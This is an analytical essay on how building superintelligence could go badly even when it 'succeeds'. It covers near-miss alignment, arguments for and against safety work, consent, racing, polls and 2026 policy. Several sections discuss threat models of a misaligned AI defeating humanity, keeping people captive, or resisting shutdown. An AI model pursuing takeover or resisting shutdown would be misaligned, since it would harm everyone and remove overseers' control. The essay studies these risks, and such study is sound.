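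Every option, including building nothing, carries a remote chance of a terrible outcome. A precaution against a flipped sign might introduce another error that is just as unlikely and just as bad. A tiny probability can guide a decision only if there is some reason to think that one option makes the outcome more likely than another does. For example, error-correcting memory makes flipped signs rarer and has no obvious way of making anything else worse. A vague fear that some line of research might lead to hell gives no comparable reason to choose one option over another.

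Most of the argument about harmful success doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In the earlier calculation, if captivity is ten times as bad as ordinary life is good, launching is a mistake at a 7% risk of captivity, or 2.2% with discounting. The commenter's 30% for a misaligned AI is well above both limits, at least if misalignment is likely. Soares's figures for strong dystopia are below both, although an outcome that extreme would be far more than ten times as bad. People who dismiss one-in-a-million chances can therefore set SignFlip aside, but they still have to decide how likely a cruel owner is.

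## Whether the argument tells against safety work or against building

People who take the risk of a harmful success seriously could respond by doing less safety work, since work that almost succeeds may lead to the worst outcomes, or by deciding not to build superintelligence.

### Tomasik's curve

In his Reducing Suffering essay on near misses, Tomasik suggests that near-miss risk varies with alignment research much as tax revenue varies with the tax rate on the Laffer curve. Revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the AI is something like a paperclip maximiser, which can't narrowly miss human values because nobody has pointed it towards them. With perfect research, the AI has the right values and the risk is again zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so further research raises or lowers it depending on which side of the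 peak we are on.

A toy model, which isn't Tomasik's, shows what follows for a decision to launch. Suppose the makers must first give the AI a goal that concerns people at all, and then get the details right. Let x be the chance that each step succeeds. If the first step fails, everyone dies. If only the second fails, the result is a near miss. With extinction worth 0, a good outcome 1 and a near miss −k, the expected value of launching is

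x² − k × x × (1 − x)

| Chance of success at each step (x) | Good outcome | Near miss | Extinction | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% | −0.08 | −0.89 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 | −2.25 |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.43 |

When k is 10, raising x makes the expected outcome worse until x reaches about 45%, and better after that. Launching remains worse than extinction until x is about 91%, so between those two points more safety work improves the expected outcome, but launching is still a mistake. The model rests on the harsh assumption that every near miss is worse than extinction.

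Nobody knows where we are on Tomasik's curve, because alignment research has no natural unit and nobody can measure x before a superintelligence exists. But we probably can't return to the left end of the curve. Companies train models on human writing to make them capable and on human preferences to make them sell. Even if every safety researcher resigned tomorrow, the next models would still learn a great deal about what people want and fear. Stopping the research now might therefore leave AI near the peak instead of returning it to something like a paperclip maximizer.

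Successful alignment may not be safe either. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with our current, flawed values could preserve large-scale suffering and even lock it in.

Tomasik points out that alignment research has major benefits for anyone who values happiness as well as the absence of suffering, and he doesn't conclude that people should do less of it. He thinks people worried about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them, for instance through Yudkowsky's separation rule, than by trying to change the total amount of research.

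### How mediocre safety work could do harm

Weak safety work could also do damage without a near miss. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that throws out the jewellery with the rubbish, so its makers have to solve a small alignment problem before they can sell it. They can then spend the revenue on developing more capable systems. If their solution works only on less capable systems, it will have helped to fund systems it can't control.

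Poor safety work can also reassure people. A regulator may approve a system because it passed a respectable-looking test that misses the real danger. One proposed check is for outsiders to interview safety researchers in confidence and publish a few facts about each organisation, such as whether it has a process for catching accidental harm and whether that process has ever led it to curtail a project. If an organisation has never curtailed one, it may have been lucky that none of its projects needed it, or the process may be a formality.

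Good alignment work is dangerous in a different way, because it makes AI more useful to a tyrant. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but it explicitly declines to call for a halt to alignment work. It argues that faulty alignment already harms people, that models without safeguards would help criminals, and that the stakes will rise as AI acts with less supervision. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't want to give up on alignment either. They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety" to look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. They also want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the method.

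### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reach a more general conclusion against safety work in *AI Safety*. They circulated the paper in 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* published it the following year. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her climb higher before she falls. Without it she will break a few bones, but with it she may fall from a height that kills her, so you shouldn't give it to her.

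The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

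The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, in which anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up. They don't extend the argument to every precaution, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

The second premise relies partly on the strong claim. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, going higher makes the fall no worse. If extinction were the worst thing an AI could do, the argument would likewise stop applying once AI could kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the harm from AI may have no such maximum, since AI could also enslave people and torture them for eternity.

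They consider three ways of replying, and answer each.

*Optimism* is the hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. The argument against it is that safety can only get so reliable, because it always depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also gets increasingly hard to achieve, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage takes no such precision. A powerful AI could help with safety, but its capacities for safety and harm would fluctuate, and even a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came.

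*Mitigation* means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues think it faces the same obstacles, and that undoing harm is harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling the ripple takes extremely fine control. Mitigation might also delay the failure until AI is stronger. They concede that some measures both prevent harm and limit it, like handles fixed to a rock face that a climber can still grab as she falls.

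*Holism* looks beyond the first failure. One argument is that people might learn from that failure. The paper replies that if safety work is a mistake in one attempt to build AI, it is a mistake in every attempt. Another is that AI's benefits might outweigh the eventual disaster. The paper calls these benefits speculative, since an AI that gave people longer lives could also make those lives horrific. A third is that if the disaster is coming anyway, people might as well prevent the smaller ones before it. The paper questions whether anyone can be sure of the disaster, because a superintelligence might ignore people as people ignore ants. It admits that such cases need careful weighing, and that it has no knock-down argument against the hope that one serious failure would end all AI development.

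### Which premise to reject

The first premise looks like the obvious one to reject, because nobody can be certain that AI will fail. But a little doubt isn't enough. Suppose that without safety work AI is certain to fail and do harm h, and that with safety work it fails with probability f and does a larger harm H. Safety work is then worthwhile only if

f × H < h

If the later failure would be a hundred times as bad, safety work has to bring the chance of failure below 1%.

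The second premise is weaker, because it assumes that the first failure settles how things turn out for the whole world. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but a company whose AI has killed 10,000 people might build another, and so might its competitors.

In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first disaster then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues class holism as a challenge to the third premise. But someone who saves the village can accept that premise, because the rescue does make the first disaster bigger. The mistake is in the second premise, which says that a bigger first disaster means a worse world.

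The advice to withhold safety therefore works only if an early failure makes people stop, or teaches them enough to prevent worse ones. If people are capable of stopping after 10,000 deaths, it would be better to stop before those deaths. One forum reader made a related objection to Cappelen and colleagues, that the main safety measure people now argue for is a pause. Like persuading the climber to come down, a pause keeps AI's power low, so the third premise isn't true of it. Their paper lists a ban on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from its argument.

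### When a weaker AI might be worse

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a LessWrong essay, gives another reason to doubt the second premise. It considers only cases in which a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) defeats humanity, and argues that people would suffer more if the ASI were weaker.

A very capable AI might kill everyone within hours or days. A weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder methods, and might also need people afterwards, as workers or as parts of systems it couldn't yet build from scratch. The essay compares this with factory farming, which people rely on because they can't yet make the same products as cheaply without animals. A much more capable civilisation wouldn't need the animals. The worst AI would therefore be one strong enough to win but too weak to do without people.

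On this view, even someone who expects alignment to fail eventually should want to delay the failure, because a later one would involve a stronger AI and a quicker death. This is a reason to support safety work.

"Building a Singularity on Purpose" treats warning shots as the strongest objection to this advice. A weak AI that rebels and loses could frighten people into preventing later rebellions, whereas people would get no second chance if a strong one rebelled. How much this matters depends on whether people would use the warning well, which the essay doesn't estimate.

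The farming analogy explains why a takeover might be cruel, but not why the cruelty would last. An AI that keeps people only because it lacks better tools will probably develop them. If its goal is about people themselves, it might keep them however capable it became. *Building a Singularity on Purpose* suggests that a very capable AI would make substitutes instead, but concedes that the substitutes might be sentient too. The brief suffering during the transition would then matter much less than what the AI did in the centuries afterwards.

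### The Statement on Superintelligence

If nobody can tell how close safety work is to succeeding, that uncertainty is a stronger reason against launching than against the work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a short appeal along these lines. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

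Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

The statement's preamble mentions disempowerment and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control as well as possible human extinction, so the worry evidently extends to harmful successes. The first condition only partly guards against these, because a superintelligence that obeys a dictator is controllable. The second offers more protection, since few people would knowingly support a project that would rule them, though a majority might support one that ruled others. The prohibition also applies only to superintelligence, so a company could upload people without breaching it if the uploads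 weren't superintelligent.

Polls suggest that public buy-in doesn't exist yet, at least in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% of 2,000 adults surveyed wanted development to go as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% in the same survey thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted development only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it has an interest in these results, but an earlier poll for a different organisation had similar results. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in that poll, from September 2023, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent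 superintelligence.

A year after FLI's survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. The two polls are compatible, because CBS asked about AI in general and people can want better medical software without wanting a superintelligence.

Some of the survey answers are relevant to the risk that a successful project does harm. People in FLI's survey rated extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest among the reasons against advanced AI. CBS found that more people worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI harming people on its own. In an October 2026 poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability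 to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

### Consent

Public support might matter only because the public is good at spotting danger. The consent argument gives it a deeper role. Vox objects that a handful of chief executives decided on everyone's behalf that machines smarter than humans should exist, and that public debate then moved on to how to control them. The argument behind this complaint runs roughly as follows:

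1. Superintelligence would change everyone's life in ways that nobody could undo.
2. To impose such a change on people without their agreement wrongs them, even if it benefits them.
3. Most people haven't agreed.
4. Whoever builds it therefore wrongs most people, even if all goes well.

The clearest support for the second step comes from medicine. Suppose a surgeon repairing a patient's hernia also removes his healthy appendix without asking. The patient may be better off, since he will never get appendicitis, but he still has grounds for complaint. On this view, even the good outcome in the original table could involve a wrong.

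The argument applies best to changes that take away the chance to refuse later, so reversibility matters more than the size of the change. People change one another's lives all the time, and nobody asked the world's permission before inventing the car. But people could still regulate cars, ban them from city centres, or move to a quieter place. The argument applies less to uploading, where a volunteer can consent for herself, unless the upload goes on to take power over everyone else.

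Deciding what would count as agreement is harder. Unanimous consent is impossible, if only because infants can't give it. Häggström's suggestion of a solid majority is more practical, but in an ordinary democracy it is fair to bind people who lose a vote in large part because they can try to win the next one. An irreversible launch would remove that chance. A majority decision would still have some value, but the irreversibility is a reason to require more than 51%, as many constitutions do for changes that are hard to undo. Builders could also make the decision less final by letting communities live without the technology, though an AI powerful enough to threaten everyone might make such an exemption meaningless.

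The argument gives a reason against building, though perhaps not a decisive one. Most people would forgive a surgeon who operated without consent to save an unconscious patient's life.

### The cost of waiting

Defenders of building say that holding back means failing to rescue people whom the project might save. Bostrom compared a launch to dangerous surgery and counted death from old age among the harms of delay. He found that people alive today could accept up to a 97% risk of extinction. A legal prohibition also goes further than a failure to rescue, because it stops people who want to attempt the rescue. Someone dying of cancer could complain that healthy voters have forbidden the only project that might save her.

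The complaint is serious, but a right to rescue doesn't normally include a right to endanger bystanders. The police may stop a man who is driving his sick wife to hospital through a crowd at a hundred miles an hour, but they shouldn't stop him from driving her there carefully. Similarly, the argument doesn't justify blocking medical AI that puts nobody else at risk.

A delay has to reduce risk enough to outweigh the deaths that occur during it. If 150,000 people die each day, about 55 million die in a year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Assuming a good launch would have saved all of them, and counting only people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If it instead lowers the risk of lifelong captivity at k = 10, which counts eleven times as heavily as extinction, a reduction of about 0.06 points is enough.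 Just building the same system more slowly wouldn't achieve even that reduction.

### Whether others will build it anyway

A different reply is that restraint achieves nothing because somebody else will go ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider this argument as it applies to countries that might race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They set out the usual view as a game between two countries, with these payoffs:

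| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the 2 is too high. A race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability and makes it harder to stop when tests reveal a problem. Solving alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others include a group that uses aligned AGI to dominate the world, a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, and a gradual transfer of power to machines that are each doing what someone asked.

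They cut the payoff from 2 to 1, but this alone doesn't change the best move, because 1 is still better than 0. The more important figure is the 4. They doubt that the winner of a race would gain lasting dominance, since a rival that is only slightly behind could steal the model or sabotage the data centres. Suppose, as an extension of their example, that racing alone is worth 2.5. If q is the chance that the other side races, you should then race only if

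q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2.5 > (1 − q) × 3

which means that q must be above one in three. Each country would have a reason to hold back as long as it was fairly confident that the other would too. Inspections and treaties could supply that confidence, and a country that races destroys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they don't think that is the position today.

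The possibility of harmful success makes defeat look worse, because the winner might be a tyranny with obedient machines. It also makes victory less attractive, because the winning country could fall under the control of its own leaders or AI company.

### Positions in October 2026

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that by early October 2026, leaders of the main AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, though neither he nor Amodei promised to stop building.

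President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. He has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", although he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. The public was closer to the companies than to Trump on a slowdown. In the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

The fear of a harmful success appears in these debates, often as a reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Their worry is that AI will work but serve the wrong people. The FLI statement cites a similar worry, about lost freedom, as a reason to stop. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, came close to considering extinction and other disasters together when he wrote of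 a "narrow path between all the bad outcomes".

The most restrictive proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that their bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence. In a September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the pause and ban together and 25% opposed them. As Common Dreams describes the bill, the ban covers programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. It might therefore not cover a superintelligence that always shut down on its owner's orders, which is the kind a would-be dictator would want.
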